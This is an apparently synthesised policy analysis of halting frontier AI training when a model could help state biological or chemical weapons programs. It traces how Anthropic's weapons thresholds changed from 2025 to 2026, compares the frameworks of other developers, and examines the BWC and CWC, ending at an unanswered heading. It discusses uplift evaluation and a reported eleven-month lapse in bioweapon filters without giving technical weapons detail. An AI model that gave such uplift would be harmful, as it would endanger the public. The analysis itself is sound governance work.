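# Uplift to state weapons programs as a trigger for halting AI training

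## What would it mean to halt AI training because a model helps state weapons programs?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company trains one by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts and produces text, code and other material well. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities, and later stages add skills and shape its behavior. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

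Some researchers and executives want developers or governments to agree in advance on conditions that would require them to stop training frontier models. Such a condition is called a halt trigger. A trigger could concern a model's ability to break into computer networks or to do AI research unaided. In an agreement between governments, it could also concern a model's ability to give substantial help to a government's biological or chemical weapons program.

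### If-then commitments, thresholds and uplift

A halt trigger is a strict version of what AI policy writers call an if-then commitment. Karnofsky, who later led the development of the AI company Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. As the paper explains, those who expect it soon get protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of running tests.

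The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of ability stated in advance. In the Carnegie primer's example, a model reaches the threshold when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Thresholds of this kind are usually based on uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than without it. A model's expert knowledge gives little uplift to people who already have that knowledge. Suppose a group would succeed in 1 of 100 attempts on its own and in 20 with the model, a gain of 19 successes. A group that would succeed in 90 attempts on its own could gain at most 10. The second group might still want the model, because uplift can also mean saving time or money, or making a weapon that nobody could make before.

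### Safeguards, withheld release and halted training

Public discussion tends to conflate three consequences of crossing a threshold. In the mildest, the developer keeps training and selling models but strengthens its safeguards, for example with filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections, which are aimed mainly at people with modest resources and expertise who seek chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the measures proved feasible at reasonable cost.

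Withholding release goes further, because the developer keeps an existing model from the public. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. A withheld model can still do harm, since a state weapons program might get it through spies who steal it or a government with the legal power to demand a copy from the developer.

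Halting training stops a developer from making its next model. OpenAI's rules, as they stood in 2024, distinguished this from withholding a model's release. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI could keep developing a model that scored "high" for danger after mitigations but could not release it, while a "critical" score also stopped further development. More recently, Anthropic paused without a trigger. In November 2026 it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard, not to any incident, and that smaller-scale research continued.

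Halting training prevents a more capable model from being built, but the model that triggered the halt still exists and can still give the same help. So a halt has to come with safeguards on the existing model, or else come early. The Carnegie primer favors a buffer, in which developers act when tests suggest that the threshold is near. It adds that a developer unable to protect such a model should not even store it.

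Companies have found it hard to promise a halt on their own. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it argued that it would fall behind while less careful developers carried on. They add that the old policy had an escape clause for that situation, so the pledge was always weaker than many readers thought. Anthropic had expected from the start that some later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be beyond any single company, and it hoped to be working with governments by then. This is the best argument for having states make the promise instead of companies, although states have weapons histories of their own.

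### Whose program would the model help?

Whoever writes a weapons threshold has to decide whose gain it measures. The Carnegie primer concentrates on the lone novice, a determined and reasonably talented person with moderate time and money but no deep expertise. The model gives this person expert advice they could not otherwise get. An organized non-state group, such as a terrorist organization, has members, funds and perhaps a few trained scientists, though it usually has to hide from the police.

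A state weapons program is a weapons development effort that a government runs, funds or authorizes. In a moderately resourced program, scientists have salaries, laboratories and protection from arrest at home, but the program lacks some of the knowledge or experience it needs. Anthropic defined its top weapons threshold in terms of this kind of program from March 2025 to February 2026. A top-tier program belongs to a government that can draw on leading scientists, very large budgets and perhaps frontier models built by its own companies.

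A state weapons program differs from a terrorist group in having lawful authority, but not necessarily in having more skill. A rich terrorist organization could employ better chemists than a poor government does. How much a model helps one actor is also a poor guide to how much it helps another. A model that tutors novices through problems any government laboratory solved long ago might cross a threshold for novice uplift well before it offers state scientists anything they lack.

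Company safety policies also treat states as potential thieves of model weights. Williams and Freund mention RAND Security Level 4, a standard that would protect weights against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic now recommends it for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it unilaterally. The standard addresses how a foreign government might obtain a model, but not how much the model would help that government's weapons scientists. It also would not prevent the developer's own government from obtaining the model.

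### A specimen clause

Governments already have laws on these weapons, but none were written with AI in mind. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

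UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states, including those that never joined the two conventions, to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Non-state actors are people or groups that do not act under the lawful authority of any state.

A halt trigger about state programs might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no treaty or draft.

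> **Example clause.** Each party shall halt the training of frontier AI models under its jurisdiction when any party's model could substantially help a state biological or chemical weapons program.

To work, the clause needs five steps: a test, a finding, a report, a halt and a resumption.

The Carnegie primer describes an ideal experiment in which novices try to make a weapon with the model's help and a control group tries without it. Nobody can run this experiment, since it would mean producing real weapons. Researchers instead use harmless laboratory substitutes or quick question-and-answer tests. These can understate a model's ability if testers prompt it badly, or overstate it if the model has memorized similar questions. The comparison is even harder for a state program, because the proper control group would be a government's weapons scientists working without the model. Any government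 that has such scientists keeps them secret, so testers would have to guess what they lack.

Someone then has to decide from the test results whether the model substantially helps a state weapons program. Anthropic found this kind of decision much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Incentives make the decision harder to trust. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own complaint that costly consequences had given it a reason not to declare a threshold reached. A government facing a national halt would have a much larger reason, and the word "substantially" would leave it plenty of room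 to say no.

The specimen clause requires every party to stop when any one party's model qualifies, so it works only if the party that knows reports this to the others. The agreement would have to settle whose finding counts, whether a company's, an outside evaluator's or an intelligence agency's. It would also have to settle how much detail the report contains, because an exact account of how a model helps a weapons program is itself dangerous to circulate.

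A rule for halting training has to define "training." Anthropic's delay covered the pretraining of one model, while smaller research continued. A treaty could likewise cover only pretraining, or it could include the later training stages that also add skills. The parties would then need a way to verify that training had stopped. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the new one, so the company's documents are the only evidence of a delay. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Rival governments would have no comparable disclosure to rely on.

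Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress by January, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. States would want a firmer rule for resuming training, such as a fixed date, a vote of the parties, or proof that adequate safeguards exist. Proof of safeguards fits the if-then form best. It makes sense when the concern is a novice or a terrorist group, because filters and locked-down weights keep outsiders from using the dangerous capability, but these safeguards do not obviously keep out a government that licenses the developer, buys from it and can compel it.

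### The parties are also the suspects

The governments that promise to halt training under the specimen clause are also the ones whose weapons programs it describes. A clause about terrorist groups would instead give them a common interest against an outside party. Those that belong to the BWC and the CWC have already promised to have no such programs.

If every party has kept that promise, none of them has a program for a model to help, so the clause can apply only to states outside the conventions or to hypothetical programs. If a party has broken it, the clause relies on that government to test a model for its usefulness to a secret program, announce the result and give up further progress. The word "could" reduces this problem slightly, because a party can report that a model would help a state program without admitting to having one, though other governments may still wonder how it knew.

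### Agreements in force in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement in force appears to contain such a trigger. This is inferred from what governments have announced, so it does not rule out a secret agreement.

The United States and China have come closest to a joint arrangement on frontier AI, but it is still far from a halt. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On November 20 President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. No details followed about what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury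 Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That understanding concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how developers train it, and it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

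In the United States, the White House has a voluntary accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones the two sides discussed on December 3, including an external auditor for each company by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The list does not include a training halt, and the signatories are companies rather than governments.

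*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have the most powerful nations adopt if-then commitments and verify one another's compliance, though its main concern is AI that humans cannot control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He nevertheless wants American law to slow frontier AI development. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, one option he favors would forbid companies to train or deploy models that have reached set capability levels unless matching safeguards are in place. The responsible authorities would set those levels.

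## How have AI developers defined uplift to a state program?

Anthropic has made the most direct attempt to define a capability threshold for uplift to state weapons programs. It named such programs in its safety policy in March 2025, removed them eleven months later, and reworded the threshold again three months after that. These wordings would cover different models, and the 2026 rewrite also weakened what the company promised to do if a model crossed the threshold.

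### The 2025 threshold for state programs

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reached CBRN-4, a new threshold, if it could substantially uplift the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)".

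Anthropic listed three ways a model might uplift a state program: designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under the second, a program could count as uplifted even if the model only helped it make a familiar weapon sooner.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) gives a more exact definition. A model crosses CBRN-4 if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". This is a much harder test than the main text suggests. A model that halved the time a government laboratory needed for a known weapon would fit the example about speed, but it would fail the appendix's test because it would not have turned junior biologists into world-class ones. The appendix also mentions only biologists, so it gives no way to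 measure uplift to a chemical, radiological or nuclear program, although CBRN-4 covers all of them.

Uplift has to be measured against a baseline. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. It wrote no separate baseline for CBRN-4, but said in a footnote that it aims to measure risk throughout the policy relative to the world in 2023. Without a fixed date, testers might compare each new model only with last year's models, and a long series of modest gains might never cross the threshold.

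The policy also settled who carried the burden of proof. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Its staff had to:

- map the likely threats;
- run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the skills;
- try to draw out its best performance with the safety training removed;
- forecast how much it might still improve.

If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It did this in May 2025, when it activated the stronger ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, according to gentic.news.

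Anthropic (2026) describes the March 2025 changes as minor updates to clarify which thresholds would need more than ASL-3 protections. That doesn't explain why it chose state programs, but its security rules suggest a reason. ASL-3 security was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking from stealing a model's weights, but not the roughly ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's, or a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic justified leaving them out by saying it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That justification would no longer hold for a model that gave substantial help to state programs, so the company needed a threshold to mark where ASL-3 security stopped being enough.

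### What would crossing CBRN-4 have required?

Anthropic expected a CBRN-4 model to need ASL-4 safeguards, both on how customers used it and on the security of its weights. It promised details in a later update but never published them, because version 3 of the policy stopped listing required controls for future capability levels. Anthropic had come to think such lists were too rigid, and it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. The only real description of ASL-4 is in the 2025 policy's row on AI research, where ASL-4 security means protection against weight theft by state-level adversaries.

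Even so, the 2025 policy came close to making uplift to state programs a trigger for halting training. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. Read literally, that ruled out training a CBRN-4 model while the ASL-4 safeguards remained unwritten. But the promise was subject to the escape clause for less careful competitors, and a model could also reach the threshold during training before anyone had tested it.

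Anthropic worked out a pause procedure in detail only for the level below, ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it, staff would monitor any model still in pretraining and compare it with the first model. They would compare the two by "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used with improvements in algorithms. If the new model matched or exceeded the first, Anthropic would pause its training until ASL-3 security was in place and judged sufficient. Training could then resume even if the filters on customers' use were not ready.

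So security against theft was enough to end the pause, even though it does not prevent the developer's own government from accessing a model. Under the same policy, Anthropic would notify a relevant part of the US government whenever a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections.

### From state programs to threat actors

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons production". Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of each model, call this threshold CB-2 and the one about novices CB-1. Neither threshold still covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

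In the new wording, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". This kept the references to resources and expertise from CBRN-4 but removed the reference to states. A government program still fits the description, but so would a wealthy terrorist group with trained scientists. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for removing the reference to states.

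Version 3.0 also added a minimum level of harm, which CBRN-4 had lacked. The weapons had to have the potential to cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Chemical weapons are very unlikely to meet this minimum because they do not spread from person to person. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz seems to recognize this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), where he titles the section on these threats "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production".

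Anthropic changed the consequences of reaching the threshold more than the threshold's wording. Since version 3.0, it has kept two lists of responses for each threshold, one for itself and one for the industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the industry is far more demanding, because developers should be able to make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. That would probably require security near RAND Security Level 4, adjusted for which attackers are already bound by a credible safety regime.

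Anthropic's commitment for its top weapons tier starts from the ASL-3 package, whose 2025 security standard did not cover attacks by the states most likely to try to steal the model weights. Anthropic may well do more than it has promised, but a treaty drafter looking for a model clause can only use its written commitments.

Anthropic does not currently promise to halt or delay development when a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2). It still pledges to delay development in two situations: when it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, and when all its relevant competitors have stronger safety measures than it does. Both pledges apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, and a model could cross CB-2 without being highly capable in this sense. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free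 to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but this does not oblige it to do so.

Anthropic also no longer has to show that a model is far from the threshold. It now discusses in periodic Risk Reports whether it believes the model has crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Outside review is compulsory only for highly capable models whose reports have significant redactions, so a CB-2 crossing would not trigger it either. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi, who thought it should next time.

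### From helping a team to replacing its specialists

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the same wording. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. This means that a well-resourced team with the model could carry out the whole project, from design to use, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

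Much of the definition is in four footnotes. A well-resourced team has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading international programs. The specialists it would need number in the hundreds worldwide. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

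| | CBRN-4, March 2025 to February 2026 | Version 3.0, February to May 2026 | Version 3.3 wording, from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | Moderately resourced state program with experts; in the appendix, a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | "Threat actors", such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
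| **Gain** | Substantial uplift; in the appendix, roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team | Significant help | The model stands in for a world-leading specialist |
| **Baseline** | The world in 2023, as a general aim of the policy | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| **Harm** | No minimum stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
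| **Consequence** | ASL-4 safeguards expected but never specified; Anthropic to describe them before training such a model | ASL-3-strength protections for more uses; no promised halt | Same as version 3.0 |

Some of these changes loosened the wording, but the May change to the harm requirement went the other way. It lowered the required harm from far beyond COVID-19 to about as bad as COVID-19, so the newest wording covers weapons that the February wording excluded. The actors have also changed less than their labels, since a "moderately resourced" program of junior PhD biologists and a "well-resourced" team of recent PhDs could be much the same people.

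The two tests differ in how far the model has to advance a program. CBRN-4's appendix required roughly the ability of a whole world-class team. The 2026 wording requires the contribution of only one rare specialist, but it also requires the team to complete the entire project. Which test is harder to meet depends on the program. If a program lacks only one person, the new test is probably easier. If it is weak in many areas, neither test is easy.

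Anthropic says it made the May change "to better track the threat model of concern". If a shortage of rare experts currently prevents new pandemic weapons, it makes sense to test whether AI ends that shortage. thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path. A model could also help a program without replacing experts, for instance by saving it years of failed attempts or letting it work with fewer people.

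The two tiers also leave out one kind of uplift to states. CB-1 covers help to people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers help to expert-backed teams, but only with novel weapons of pandemic scale. Neither covers help to a government laboratory that uses a model to produce a known weapon faster or in larger quantities. Such help could have counted under CBRN-4, at least going by the main text's example about speed. Anthropic's filters may still block these requests, but the company could truthfully report that no model had crossed CB-2 while one of its models was giving this kind of help.

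Anthropic's 2026 policy still mentions states further down the same table, under a separate threshold for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Weapons development is one of its examples, and the policy recommends safeguards that hold even against users backed by top-tier states. This is arguably the closest the current text comes to describing uplift for a major power's weapons program. Anthropic does not test for such uplift, and its evaluations under this threshold currently cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

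### What has Anthropic found?

Anthropic had already developed Claude Mythos Preview before the May rewrite. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that it had probably crossed CB-1. The model could give specific information that saved even experts substantial time, and it was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Anthropic still considered the catastrophic risk in this category very low but not negligible.

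On June 9, 2026, two weeks after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because a model can greatly help a team without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

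The conclusion made little practical difference at the time. According to gentic.news, Anthropic put protective measures in place for both weapons tiers, whether or not the model had crossed the upper one. A company can take this precaution when the response is a wider set of filters. But nobody would halt training nationwide as a precaution when the model had officially not reached the threshold, so a halt would depend entirely on whether the model was found to have crossed it.

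The same article argues that thresholds of this type are biased toward a finding of "not crossed", because testers cannot run the decisive experiment and a model with ambiguous results is treated as below the threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels, so that partial evidence would have consequences. The 2026 rules do have this bias, whatever the developer's incentives. Under the 2025 rules, by contrast, failing to rule out a crossing was enough to trigger the safeguards.

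Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers the period up to July 15, made a similar but less confident finding. It did not conclude that the company's models could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. According to an article carried by Webull, the company rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that there was substantial uncertainty.

That report also discussed an internal system called Model 2, which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and reserved for use inside the company. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has to include an unreleased model in a Risk Report only if it significantly increases the risks from misalignment or automated research. A model whose only new danger was help with weapons could therefore be left out. This is defensible if the main concern is misuse by customers, since they cannot access the model. But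 that reasoning does not apply to state programs, which might obtain an unreleased model anyway.

The August report also showed that safeguards can fail after a company has correctly decided to apply them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to the article on Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that other such gaps might exist.

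### Would Mythos 5 have crossed the earlier thresholds?

The main text of CBRN-4 required a model to "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programs with expert teams. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors. The company never explained how the two adverbs differ, and in ordinary English they mean nearly the same thing. The difference between the actors is larger. A weaker program usually lacks more knowledge, so it might gain more from the same model, but it might gain less if using the model's advice took equipment or skills that only the richer team had. On balance, Mythos 5 appears to have crossed the threshold or come very close.

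The appendix to version 2.2 is less clear. Significant uplift to a strong team does not show that junior biologists could match a world-class state program. Mythos 5 might have fallen well short of enabling that.

But the burden of proof probably would have decided the matter, because the 2025 rules let Anthropic release a model with ASL-3 safeguards only after confirming that it was sufficiently far from the next threshold. The company probably could not have confirmed this for a model that it believed gave significant uplift to well-resourced threat actors. Without that confirmation, it would have had to either treat Mythos 5 as a CBRN-4 model and explain what ASL-4 meant before deploying it, or rely on the escape clause.

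Mythos 5 could significantly help threat actors, which nearly matches the February 2026 wording of the CB-2 threshold. The only open question under that wording is whether it could help them toward a weapon far worse than COVID-19, since the finding about uplift does not specify the scale of harm. If it could, Mythos 5 would have crossed CB-2 under that wording, which Anthropic had replaced two weeks before it published the card.

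The timing of Anthropic's revision is a problem. An if-then commitment is useful because people set the condition before they know which model will meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened when the wording changes shortly before a borderline result. The evidence does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to let Mythos 5 through. The same revision lowered the harm requirement, and Anthropic applied extra protections anyway. thezvi expects developers to reword a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He would prefer them to honor thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, and to require much stronger reasons to change a rule while a decision under it is pending.

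### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers have written top weapons tiers without mentioning state programs. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for help to novices and a "Critical" level above it. A model can reach Critical in biology and chemistry in two ways. One is by enabling an expert, who need not work for a state, to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The other is by doing all the work of producing a biological threat without human intervention, once people have connected it to suitable tools and equipment.

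The second route is an actor-neutral trigger, which describes what the model can do without specifying who would benefit. Testers would not have to guess what a secret government laboratory lacks. But less independent models might give a state's scientists a great deal of help well before any model met this trigger.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to stop developing any model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt can end. Anthropic similarly left its ASL-4 standard unwritten, but OpenAI stated what would happen in the meantime.

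Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets a threshold for models that give "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Medium-resourced actors could perhaps include a modest state program but not a major power's, so the threshold is of little use for judging uplift to the governments most likely to negotiate a halt. If a model crosses the threshold, the framework calls for security and deployment measures.

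Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 classifies the people who might misuse a model by skill, not by whether they work for a state. It calls for stopping development at its "Critical" level, which a model reaches if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists and the company cannot reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes this a poor test for state programs, because a government with its own scientists, time and money usually has some other way to get the same result. A model that only made the government's work quicker or cheaper would not uniquely enable it.

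## What do the biological and chemical weapons treaties assume about their parties?

A company can write "state program" into its safety policy without accusing anyone. Doing the same is more awkward for governments that belong to the BWC and the CWC, because each has promised not to have such a program. How awkward it is depends on exactly what they promised and whether anyone checks compliance.

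### Judging weapons by their purpose

In Article I of the BWC, each state party (a state legally bound by the treaty) undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease. The ban depends on both type and quantity, so a stock that would be reasonable for testing a vaccine could be illegal if it were a thousand times larger. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

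Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion because it judges an agent by its purpose and doesn't list banned germs. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, a legal commentary, describes the wording as broad and technologically neutral. The parties have confirmed that reading several times. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference, where they periodically review the treaty, declared that Article I covers artificially created agents regardless of how they are made, and that it applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant sciences. The parties reaffirmed the article's scope in 2016, as the British minister Alan Duncan (2017) told Parliament.

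*The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that this is enough for AI, because a pathogen designed by AI, or a weapon built with a language model's advice, still uses a biological agent and is therefore covered by the BWC. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), which NTI also published and which was an entry in a competition for young biosecurity researchers, argues instead that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It proposes that the treaty also cover damage to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with computing. The first paper is right about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in the ordinary sense, but it shows only that the treaty covers the weapon. A halt trigger would have to apply earlier, when there is a model and perhaps no weapon.

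The CWC has its own version of the criterion. Article II counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what parties must declare and what inspectors visit, but an unlisted chemical is still a chemical weapon if a state makes it to poison people.

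### Duties about other people's weapons

Under Article III of the BWC, parties may not transfer the banned items to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies and terrorist groups. They also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organization to manufacture or otherwise acquire the items. This second prohibition does not mention private groups. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it more broadly than the treaty text does, writing in *Biological Weapons Convention* that parties may not assist "anyone".

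The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has no such gap. In Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. They also promise never to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the treaty forbids parties to do. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, takes "anyone" to include individuals, groups and other states.

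The two assistance rules also cover different kinds of help. The BWC bars helping a state to *manufacture or acquire* a weapon, whereas the CWC bars helping anyone carry out a forbidden activity, which includes *developing* a weapon. The difference would matter for AI because a model might contribute only design work.

Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" biological weapons work on its territory or anywhere under its control. In practice this has meant criminal laws, laboratory security and export controls. The article works well against private groups, but it relies on the government to enforce these measures, so it adds little when the government itself runs the program.

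Article X of the BWC gives parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and a duty to facilitate it. The treaty's Review Conference said in 2011 that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. A government that wants to keep a powerful biology model from foreigners therefore has to consider that the treaty encourages scientific exchange as well as limiting dangerous help.

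### In what sense does the BWC assume compliance?

The people who negotiated the BWC recognized that a party might cheat, so they included a procedure for complaints and a promise to help the victims of a violation. But under the treaty, no party can have a biological weapons program and remain a member in good standing.

The original parties had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. States that join later must do so before joining, according to the 2011 understandings. After that, a party with a weapons program is in breach. Likewise, the annual forms that parties exchange to build confidence in one another have a place for current defensive programs and past offensive ones, but none for a current offensive program. Many parties do not submit the forms.

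A government that wants a biological weapons program must leave the BWC to avoid breaching it. A party can withdraw under Article XIII by giving three months' notice and telling the UN Security Council what extraordinary events led to its decision. No party has done so, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). This doesn't prove that every party has complied, because a government can stay in the treaty and run a program in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

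If one party to the Biological Weapons Convention suspects another of a violation, it can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and should include all the evidence it has. Parties have rarely used either procedure. In June 2022 Russia requested a formal consultative meeting about biological laboratories in Ukraine, only the second such meeting in the treaty's history. In October it lodged the first Article VI complaint, and in November the Security Council declined to adopt its draft resolution, according to UNODA. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including the United States and China, whose companies build many of the leading AI models.

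The CWC is different because its drafters expected some parties to have stockpiles when they joined and wrote rules for that situation.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons a state has when it joins** | Must already be gone | State declares them within 30 days, then destroys them under inspection |
| **Former weapons laboratories** | Voluntary forms in practice | State must declare sites built or used mainly for weapons development since 1946 |
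| **Routine inspections** | None | Declared weapons sites and certain chemical plants |
| **Suspicion about another party** | Consultation, then a complaint to the Security Council | Request for clarification, then a challenge inspection |
| **Defensive programs** | Voluntary forms in practice | Annual report to the OPCW |

For a time, a CWC party could openly have chemical weapons and still comply with the treaty, provided that it declared them and followed the destruction schedule. It could not develop weapons in the meantime. A CWC party with an undeclared program today is in breach, just as it would be under the BWC. The main difference is that the other CWC parties can have its compliance checked. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes challenge inspections as possible "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

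Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that BWC parties could adopt the structured format of CWC declarations without taking on new legal obligations. That might make their statements easier to compare, but nobody could check them on site. Efforts to add verification to the BWC have gone on for decades, and CBW Events reports that in August 2026 negotiators were still settling what discussions of verification might cover.

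The CWC's inspections would also be of limited use for AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the treaty rests on controlling chemicals and production sites, while AI moves the risk to algorithms, data and models. This is a fair description of the inspections but too strong for the ban itself, since the general purpose criterion covers a weapon however it was designed. An inspector can sample a tank or count shells, but has no established way to tell from a model's weights what its owner intends to use it for. OPCW advisers are working on the subject, and OPCW (2026) lists risks and indicators of misuse among the topics for its temporary working group on AI.

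### Does training a general model breach either treaty?

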